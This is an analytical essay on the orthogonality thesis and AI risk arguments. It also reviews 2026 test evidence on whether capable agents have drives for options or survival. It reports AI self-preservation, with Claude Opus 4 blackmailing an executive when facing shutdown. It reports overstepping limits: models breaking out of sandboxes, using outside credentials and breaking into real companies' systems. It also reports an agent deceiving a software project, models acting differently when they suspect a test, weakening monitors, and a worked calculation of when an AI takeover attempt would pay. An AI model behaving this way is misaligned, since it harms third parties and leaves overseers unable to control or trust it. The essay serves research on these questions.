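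Müller and Cannon's version of the argument has two premises. The first, which they call the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both, but each for a different sense of "intelligence". The singularity claim is about general intelligence, the kind people have, but much more of it. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, skill at finding means to a given goal without questioning the goal. The argument isn't helped if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, because orthogonality would then hold only for the instrumental part.

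Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using one meaning of intelligence throughout. In one version, both premises are about general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, including on ethical grounds, and sometimes change them. Someone brought up to care only about counting sand could come to doubt that it was worthwhile. A machine that greatly exceeded human thinking should also be able to do this, so they see no reason to believe it could keep just any goal.

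Suppose instead that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, already plays far better than people and threatens nobody. Müller and Cannon say it is harmless because it works inside a fixed "frame", the set of things that count as relevant to a problem. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while a general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child can step outside the frame of the game and let the child win.

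Omohundro's chess machine becomes dangerous only when it starts to think about things outside the game, such as electricity supplies and its opponents' psychology. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine able to do that has more than instrumental intelligence, and they ask why it would not also think about its own goal.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a vastly improved Go player, AlphaGo+++. According to the risk argument, it can think, for example, that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that dominating the world or killing everyone would improve its chances. But it apparently can't think, for example, that winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that world domination might violate people's rights, or that some things are more important than its winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find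 this distinction arbitrary.

Müller and Cannon also consider two extra assumptions that might save the argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so a machine would have nothing to discover by reflecting on its goals. But then those who warn of extinction could call it bad only by their own standards, and Müller and Cannon say that proponents of the argument have neither stated nor defended this assumption. The second is that a machine might see that its goal is wrong but have no motive to change it. That would raise further questions, such as whether a machine without motivation would be a threat at all.

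### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon had listed four ways in which a highly intelligent system might keep a bad goal, and rejected them all because people do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. Häggström, a mathematician, takes the four cases in turn:

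- The system can't reflect on its goals. Häggström rules this out, since a superintelligent system would have every mental ability that people have.
- It can reflect but doesn't. It would think about its instrumental goals all the time, but how often it would examine its final goal is an open question, and the answer may depend on its design.
- It reflects but never revises its final goal. Häggström expects this to be the usual result.
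- It revises its goal but doesn't act on the new one. Häggström rules this out too, because in AI theory a system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve.

The deciding case is a machine that reflects on its goal without changing it, and Häggström uses Omohundro's argument to explain why it would keep the goal. A paperclip maximizer that considers caring about ecosystems instead can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce, and switching would nearly always produce fewer.

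Häggström imagines one exception, in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor comes across. If it obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, about as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximizer changes its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

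Häggström distinguishes between being able to consider a thought and accepting it. AlphaGo+++, a superintelligent Go player, could consider everything on both lists. But intelligence also involves rejecting what is false, so a more intelligent system is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether AlphaGo+++ would accept that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal, depends on what "utility" means. If it means games won, and the number of games won stays the same, the thought is false because the utility is zero. If it means pleasure minus suffering, AlphaGo+++ may well accept the thought as true and carry on anyway, because its goal is to win at Go.

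#### A reservation about moral realism

This reply assumes that "better" must mean better by the machine's own standard or by someone else's. Häggström admits that this could be wrong, because there might be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent might be able to learn them, and knowing them might compel it to act on them. He calls the combination of these three claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, the paperclip maximizer would abandon paperclips, and insisting that it would keep its goal by definition would be partly circular.

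Some people find the combination plausible. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that something vastly more intelligent than any person would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would act accordingly. After considering objections, it gives the orthogonality thesis about a 50% chance of being true. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces the dispute to David Hume, who held that a perfectly rational being could have any values, and Immanuel Kant, who held that a fully rational being would also be moral. Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not certain. He adds that a machine could certainly keep its values separate from its reasoning, but that not every AI has to be designed that way.

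Even the Tall Order might not protect people. If pleasure were objectively all that matters, a machine might turn every human brain into something that produces more pleasure per kilogram. One possibility between a single true morality and complete freedom is that reflection would lead machines to one of several stable sets of goals, depending on where they started. Designers would then have to choose the starting point well.

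Häggström concludes that the Tall Order lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Suppose there is a 10% risk if the Tall Order is false and none if it is true. Someone who thinks it is 20% likely to be true should put the risk at 8%.

#### What each side leaves standing

Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could cause great damage, perhaps a catastrophe. This is close to what the four-premise argument requires, which is competence at tasks that bring power, not general intelligence. They are right that such a system must be able to reason about things beyond the Go board.

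However, the line between their two lists isn't arbitrary, because every thought on the first list is about what would help the machine win, and a machine that overlooked it would play less successfully. A machine can also understand honour, which helps it predict people, without treating honour as a reason to act. Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI with a utility function shows that, in theory, understanding can be very broad while the goal stays fixed. It considers every computable environment, so it has no narrow frame to step out of, and nothing in its design revises its utility function.

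But we can't infer from AIXI how often trained machines would change their goals, and Häggström's reply is less secure on this question. It assumes that the machine has a single clear final goal by which it judges every alternative. A machine with several conflicting goals might settle the conflict differently after reflecting, as people do. Southan and colleagues' argument that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals also suggests that a machine might change its goals.

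Müller and Cannon leave it uncertain which goals would last, but they don't show that the risk argument is invalid. A change of goal would protect people only if it led to better values and came before the harm. Reflection could also turn a harmless machine into a dangerous one.

### Prediction, steering and a loaded definition

In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it. The book's online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, compares an intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster in a wheel have little in common inside, but both turn another form of energy into motion.

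Yudkowsky and Soares separate the two kinds of work because an examiner can score predictions against a single reality. The scoring rule has to reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster thinks the sky has an 80% chance of being blue and a 20% chance of being grey. If the score is simply the probability given to what happens, an honest forecast scores 0.68 on average, while claiming to be certain of blue scores 0.8. Scoring by the logarithm of the probability fixes this, because a forecaster who is certain and wrong scores minus infinity. Under a good rule, better forecasters tend to agree with each other.

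Agents that are better at steering don't necessarily agree, because they may have different goals. Two opposing generals can be equally skilled. If Alice likes pepperoni pizza and Bob likes pineapple, and they end up with pineapple, Bob has steered well and Alice has steered badly. The definition therefore makes intelligence relative to a goal, which leaves room for the premise that competence can go with almost any goal.

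Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book, objects that this definition assumes the argument's conclusion, because including steering in intelligence makes every sufficiently intelligent system a world-shaping agent by definition. The review treats understanding and acting as different capacities. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a journey time without driving the car or clearing the traffic. The review describes language models as predictors that don't steer, and says that companies turn them into agents by adding planning components that engineers design and can inspect.

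The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers the reply that good prediction itself takes steering. To predict how the physical world will behave, a scientist may have to design an experiment, notice halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change the plan. Even deciding what to think about next is a kind of steering. The reviewer in Reason answers that this shows only that systems unable to act will make some predictions less accurately. A weather model that could run experiments would be more accurate, but it still couldn't control the weather.

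The reviewer is right that the last premise of the risk argument still needs separate evidence, because a predictor that steers its own calculations need not have any aim for the outside world. But the charge of tautology goes too far. Yudkowsky and Soares count the chess program Stockfish as steering, though it steers only chessboards. They also say they have no objection to other definitions, since "words are just words". If "intelligence" means prediction alone, their argument becomes one about machines that both predict and steer. People might still build such machines, and the distinction between a trained predictor and a designed planner offers limited reassurance when the trained model itself chooses an agent's next action.

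Apart from the dispute over definitions, the reviewer argues that even a superintelligent machine's abilities would be constrained, because markets, societies and ecosystems respond to interference in ways nobody can fully predict. This is a stronger objection to the idea of a machine with perfect control than to the premise that a machine could escape control. Escaping requires the machine to outdo the people trying to stop it, who face the same unpredictable world.

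### Risk from a built-in drive

A drive-based definition may still leave reason for concern. It rules out an intelligent machine with an arbitrary goal, but on Wissner-Gross's account the machine's goal is instead control over possible futures. When Gizmodo asked about keeping an AI confined, he said that AIs "may be fundamentally antithetical to being boxed", and that one might even redefine general AI as the result of a process that tries to avoid confinement.

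This gives an argument for risk that doesn't use the orthogonality thesis:

1. A highly intelligent system tries to keep as many futures as possible open to itself.
2. Human control closes off many of those futures.
3. Such a system may become able to remove that control.
4. People may build one.

The risk argument doesn't need instrumental convergence either, because the system seeks control for its own sake. Suppose a laboratory robot can bring about 4 outcomes while its door is locked and 1,024 if it gets out. Its empowerment is 2 bits inside and 10 bits outside. A robot driven by empowerment therefore always has a reason to leave, whereas one whose only goal is to sort the laboratory's samples has none if the staff will let it finish. The first robot also never has enough empowerment, because each doubling of the number of outcomes adds another bit.

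Asked whether such machines would be friendly, Wissner-Gross said there was no universal answer yet. In the simulation with the shared string, two discs cooperated because that opened up more futures for both. But he also observed that high-speed trading programs compete for scarce resources and have become largely indifferent to the slower human economy. Cooperation of this kind lasts only while people add more to the machine's options than they take away.

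There is little evidence that this drive would produce a highly competent machine. In an early simulation of an agent on a pogo stick, the agent pushed up and down in a way that broke the simulation, and Wissner-Gross compared this to an AI escaping from its box. That falls far short of outwitting a security team, and Kappen's objection casts doubt on whether the published equation explains even the simpler results. But the drive could be dangerous even if it doesn't produce competence, because an engineer could add it to a machine that was competent for other reasons.

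A drive towards self-maintenance raises a similar problem, since switching the system off would stop it from maintaining itself. A drive to preserve humanity's options would be less worrying, but most drive-based definitions specify a drive to preserve the system's own options.

### Arguments that avoid the word

Chalmers tests whether a dispute is merely verbal by banning the disputed word, in this case "intelligence". In *The Singularity*, published a year earlier, he had already removed the word from part of the risk argument. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people would be better at designing machines, so it could design a still more intelligent one, and repeating this would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers replaces intelligence in the argument with two capacities, G and H.

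G is a self-amplifying capacity: a system with more of it can create systems with proportionately more of it again. Programming skill might be an example. H is any capacity that people care about and that a large enough increase in G would raise, such as the ability to do science or to take over the world. If people can create a system with more G than they have, and nothing interferes, G will grow enormously and H will grow with it.

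The word "proportionately" matters because G may level off if the gains shrink. If each generation of machines has 10% more G than the last, G will have grown more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, G will grow by less than 22% in total. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. Increasing G might also not improve other capacities, since better programmers are not necessarily better at making peace. And people or machines might choose not to use G to build successors, which Chalmers thinks is the most likely way for the process to stop.

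This argument supports the premise that a machine may become able to escape control, and it doesn't depend on a general measure of intelligence. It doesn't establish what the machine would want. Chalmers discusses systems that answer questions or carry out set tasks but have no goals of their own. These would probably be safer, but he expects people to build more independent systems eventually. He adds that a powerful machine could be dangerous without being hostile. If it valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence, he would not expect people to survive in the long run.

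Carlsmith goes further by also spelling out what sort of agency the argument needs. Carlsmith uses "intelligence" as a loose label for abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, and invites readers to put that list in its place. The argument itself is about systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability, the skill at tasks that bring power.
- Agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
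- Strategic awareness, which means that the model is good enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

AlphaGo plans, but its model covers only the Go board, so it has no strategic awareness. A text predictor may produce an excellent business plan when asked, but it isn't a planner in this sense unless it chooses its words to advance some objective. A thermostat keeps a room warm without planning anything. A system that can only answer questions may still qualify if it plans its answers to bring about some outcome.

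Carlsmith's argument then makes six claims about what will happen by 2070: (1) it will become possible and affordable to build such systems; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive enough to use; (4) some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5%, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* treats the argument as a leading formulation of the case for risk.

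Instead of the orthogonality thesis, Carlsmith's six steps include the engineering claim that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look useful. Carlsmith also sets aside machines that value power for its own sake, although training might produce them if seeking power helped them perform well.

Carlsmith later judged that this account had left instrumental convergence too vague. *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025) points out that a system can be capable of planning without its plans controlling what it does. For instrumental convergence to apply, the system must act on its plans, stick to them, and care about results in the world far enough ahead. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, may have no time to steal extra computing power, however useful that would be. Seeking power must also look better to the system than its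 best alternative, all things considered.

Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at −50, and carrying on with its work at 20. Attempting the takeover would be its best option only if the chance of success were above about 47%. If it also disliked the deception involved, so that both success and failure were worth 30 less, the chance would have to be above about 67%. People could therefore make the attempt less attractive by improving their defences, by shaping what the system dislikes, or by giving it a better alternative. Greater competence raises the chance of success. If the system were certain to succeed, the takeover would be worth 70 even with the deception, so carrying on with its work would be the better option only if it were worth more than 70.

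## Whether competence and drive come together in today's AI systems

Whether highly competent systems nearly always have a built-in drive is an empirical question. The most capable systems available to study are language models that work as agents, taking many steps with tools such as a web browser. Suppose someone tells such an agent to book a flight, and it takes over a second computer without permission. This requires competence, but the agent could have any of several motives. If it uses the computer to compare fares and then gives it up, it was probably serving its assigned goal. If it uses the computer to promote a favourite airline, it has some other final goal. If it keeps the computer after the booking and has no particular use for it, that looks more like a general drive for options.

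### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* scores a system by how much better an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming it has a certain goal than by assuming it acts at random. In the paper's main example, a mouse stands between two squares, sees which one has cheese, and moves left or right. An observer who assumes random movement gives each direction a probability of 1/2 and gets a logarithmic score of −0.69 nats. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, an observer who assumes it wants cheese can predict every move and scores 0. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.69 nats.

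A mouse that goes the right way 80% of the time is harder to predict. The observer predicts it best by assuming that it wants cheese but errs one time in five. That prediction scores −0.50, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. In general, MacDermott and colleagues work out the most random behaviour that would reach each possible level of success, then use whichever of these behaviours best predicts the system.

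This allows for imperfect agents, but it doesn't separate a lack of skill from a lack of effort. The mouse that errs one time in five gets 0.19 whether it has a poor sense of smell and is doing its best, or smells perfectly well and doesn't care much about cheese.

The measure also can't always distinguish a final goal from an instrumental one. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through some intermediate step, it will score at least as high for the step as for the outcome. For example, a mouse that can get cheese only by reaching a certain door will score at least as high for reaching the door as for getting the cheese. A high score for gaining access to computers would therefore not show that an agent wanted access for its own sake.

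#### Full use of a model's abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with the problem of skill by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

Goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

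Everitt and colleagues tested this with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In the simplest task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the readings are noisy. For an 8 cm block, a single reading is typically off by about 0.8 cm, and the average of 16 readings by 0.2 cm. To find out how well a model can measure, they gave it a task that involved only measuring and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured just as carefully during the tower task.

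Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model's measuring skill would allow towers of 16.8 cm, but the ones it builds average 15.9 cm. Its towers are 0.9 cm taller than the random average, out of a possible 1.8 cm, so it scores 0.5. A model that measures less accurately, with skill that allows only 15.9 cm, would score 1 for the same towers.

The other tasks were to plan how to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build the towers as well as plan them, and to do both without knowing the heights in advance. When the models had to build the towers, the program replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

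Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. Most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All the models took fewer readings per block when measuring was only part of the job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, but went ahead without doing so.

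Skill and goal-directedness did not always go together. No model planned and built the two towers perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because, although they were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, they did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement.

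The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained well short of what its abilities allowed. The length of the conversations doesn't fully explain the shortfall, since the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation.

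These results concern an assigned goal, so they don't show whether a model has final goals of its own. Everitt and colleagues note that training may have given the models competing aims, such as keeping answers short. But the results are slight evidence against a general drive to learn as much as possible. Readings were free and unlimited, so a system with that drive would have kept measuring, whereas most of these models stopped too early even for their assigned task.

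The models are also old by current standards, and they were tested only in the blocks setting. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) extends the approach by also examining an agent's internal activity. In behavioural tests, the agent coped well with instrumental goals and with changes that left a task equally hard, but irrelevant cues resembling a goal could affect it. The researchers then used probes, simple programs for reading information from a network's internal activity, to check whether the agent represented facts relevant to its goal before and after it reasoned. Probes could help where behaviour is ambiguous, although a system can represent a fact without wanting anything, as a chess program does when it represents its opponent's threats.

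### Competence and unwanted behaviour in Claude models

If a drive for options or survival came with competence, more capable models should show more of the behaviour it would produce. Tests by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, do not show this simple pattern.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test with more than 1,800 scenarios. Each scenario put a model in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%. Two other recent models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, did so in 5.1% and 3.3%.

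Mythos 5.2's sandbox results can't be due to a general loss of skill. The model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5, and a Mozilla engineer said it roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searches for flaws in Firefox. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds that the new models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

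Most of the scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox, so a model that stayed inside usually had to leave its task undone. Everitt and colleagues would count this as lower goal-directedness towards the assigned goal. They point out that many ethical principles call for this. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud.

The same feature limits what the test can show about a drive. When leaving the sandbox is the only way to finish a task, an agent that wants to finish and an agent that wants more options both have a reason to leave. The 39% rate for Mythos 5 could reflect either motive. The 3.1% rate for Mythos 5.2 is better evidence about a drive, because a strong drive for options should have made it leave much more often.

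The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of competence, because the models also differ in their training, and developers try to train out behaviour they don't want. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is strong evidence that a more competent model can behave better, but it doesn't show how a more competent model would behave without training against unwanted behaviour.

#### Self-preservation

Anthropic's earlier results come closer to showing a drive to survive. In 2025 tests set in a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail and other misconduct in as many as 96% of scenarios, according to The Jerusalem Post. It was most likely to do so when it faced replacement or a conflict between its assigned goals. In one run, after finding emails suggesting that it would soon be shut down, it threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair.

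Anthropic later traced the blackmail mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself, and said it had completely removed the behaviour from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If this explanation is right, the model learned a pattern of self-preservation from its training text, and further training removed it while the models became more capable. That would be hard to reconcile with the view that self-maintenance is part of being intelligent, and would fit better with Heylighen's view that language models absorb values from human writing.

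Newer models still act on motives that nobody assigned. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes cases in which a model disobeyed a user in order to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human coworker. These motives look more like final goals acquired in training than like means to the user's goal. But protecting another model isn't self-preservation, and the variety of motives doesn't suggest a single drive. The cases also don't show how common such behaviour is, because Anthropic collected them as examples of possible failures.

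### Unrequested means to an assigned goal

Incidents in the summer of 2026 show that an assigned goal can be enough to produce serious misbehaviour. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes how OpenAI's models, looking for the answers to a test problem, got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

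Escaping would have served either the goal of passing the test or a drive for options, so the models' behavior after they escaped is more informative. They went after the answers to the test, as an agent whose only goal was to pass would do. An agent that wanted options for their own sake would have had no special interest in the answers.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the cause was not a decision to break out. The incidents show that the models were competent enough to attack real systems and that they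 pursued their assigned task. They are poor evidence of a willingness to harm real people, since the models had reason to think that everything was simulated.

A case at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is harder to excuse in this way. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* recounts that a Claude Mythos agent first rejected one approach because it would cause real harm. It then targeted a real software project that it wrongly connected with the test, and tried to deceive the people who ran it. At times the agent reasoned as if the situation were a simulation, but it eventually concluded that the consequences were real and carried on.

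Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It did so to complete its task, so the deception was an instrumental goal in practice, as instrumental convergence would predict. The agent had at first treated avoiding harm as decisive, but the case suggests that this concern did not reliably outweigh its assigned goal. The case gives little support to a drive-based definition, because the agent was still working on the test.

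Records of ordinary use support the same conclusion. In a September 2026 document on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and says these were aimed at completing the user's task rather than at "any independent goal". This rate can't be compared directly with the 21% for the same model in the sandbox test, because the sandbox scenarios nearly always gave the model a reason to get around a restriction and most ordinary requests don't.

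All the summer's reported incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, where the agent's task was to attack something. They show that agents can adopt harmful means without a drive, but not how often agents would do so in other work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system, introduced after the incidents, that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action and ends the task. Fewer successful escapes could now mean better safeguards rather than better behaviour, so researchers would have to count the attempts.

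### When a model suspects a test

The main weakness of this evidence is that models often suspect they are being tested, and they may behave differently outside tests. Mythos 5.2 and its publicly available version, Fable 5.2, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic believes this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

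Anthropic also looked for cases where a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of behavioural tests, and a judge rated each from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts rated 6 or more as 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little idea of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

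Test awareness could have lowered Mythos 5.2's measured rate of leaving the sandbox by a little or a lot. Suppose it affected the same 43% of the sandbox scenarios and kept the model inside in all of them. The measured 3.1% would then come entirely from the other 57%, where the model would have left about 5.4% of the time. If, without test awareness, it would have left at that same rate in the affected scenarios, its true rate is about 5.4%, still far below Mythos 5's 39%. If it would have left in half of the affected scenarios, its true rate is about 25%.

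A model may also behave worse when it suspects it is in a simulation. It may attack a system that it would have left alone had it known the system was real, which is one possible reading of Anthropic's three incidents. A test in which models suspect a simulation could therefore overstate some risks and understate others.

Still, suspicion alone probably doesn't explain the differences between models. Awareness affected a choice in 35% of Mythos 5.1's transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5's, yet Mythos 5.1 used outside credentials or files more than six times as often. The comparison is rough, because the percentages come from a different set of tests than the credential and file use, and equal awareness could affect the models differently. But if suspicion explained the whole improvement, it would have to have restrained Opus 5.5 much more than Mythos 5.1.

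Goal-directedness scores have a similar weakness. If a model held back when researchers tested its abilities separately, they would underestimate what it could do. Its performance on the full task would then look closer to its best than it was, and its score would be too high.

Reading a model's reasoning can help reveal its motives, but this may be getting less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers often have one AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and the text in which it plans them. It finds that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. This could make it harder to show that an agent's unwanted actions served only the user's task, since the actions alone often fit more than one motive.

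A result that is accurate for today's models might not hold for the next ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognize they are being tested more often than the company believes.

### Observations that would favour each side

In most published tests, an assigned goal and a drive would lead an agent to the same action. They would lead to different actions in the situations in this table.

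| Situation | Agent with only its assigned goal | Agent with a strong drive for options or survival |
|---|---|---|
| It can do the task just as well inside the sandbox, but there is a way out | Has no reason to leave | Leaves if it wants more options |
| It has finished the task and still has extra access | Has no reason to keep the access | Keeps it |
| Shutting itself down would help the task | Shuts down | Resists |
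| Nobody has given it a task | Has no reason to seek access | Seeks access or protects itself |

Behaviour in the right-hand column would support the drive theorists only if it were general across models. A single model that resists shutdown may have learned to do so from stories about AI, as Anthropic thinks Claude Opus 4 did. The claim that competent systems nearly always have a drive would have much more support if the behaviour appeared in models from many developers, trained on different text, and grew stronger as models became more competent, even when developers trained against it.

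A goal-relative view would be favoured over one based on a built-in drive if highly competent agents used extra access when a task needed it, gave it up afterwards and accepted shutdown, and if differences between models followed their training rather than their ability. The incidents of 2026 fit the first part of this pattern, since the agents' unrequested actions mostly served their tasks, but these incidents provide little evidence about what agents do with their access after finishing.

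Either result would be convincing only if the agents couldn't tell the test from ordinary work. Researchers could compare the same model's behaviour when it suspects a test and when it doesn't, or search records of real use for the situations in the table. They would also need to report cases where nothing happened, because a collection of incidents can't show how often competent agents pass up an opportunity.
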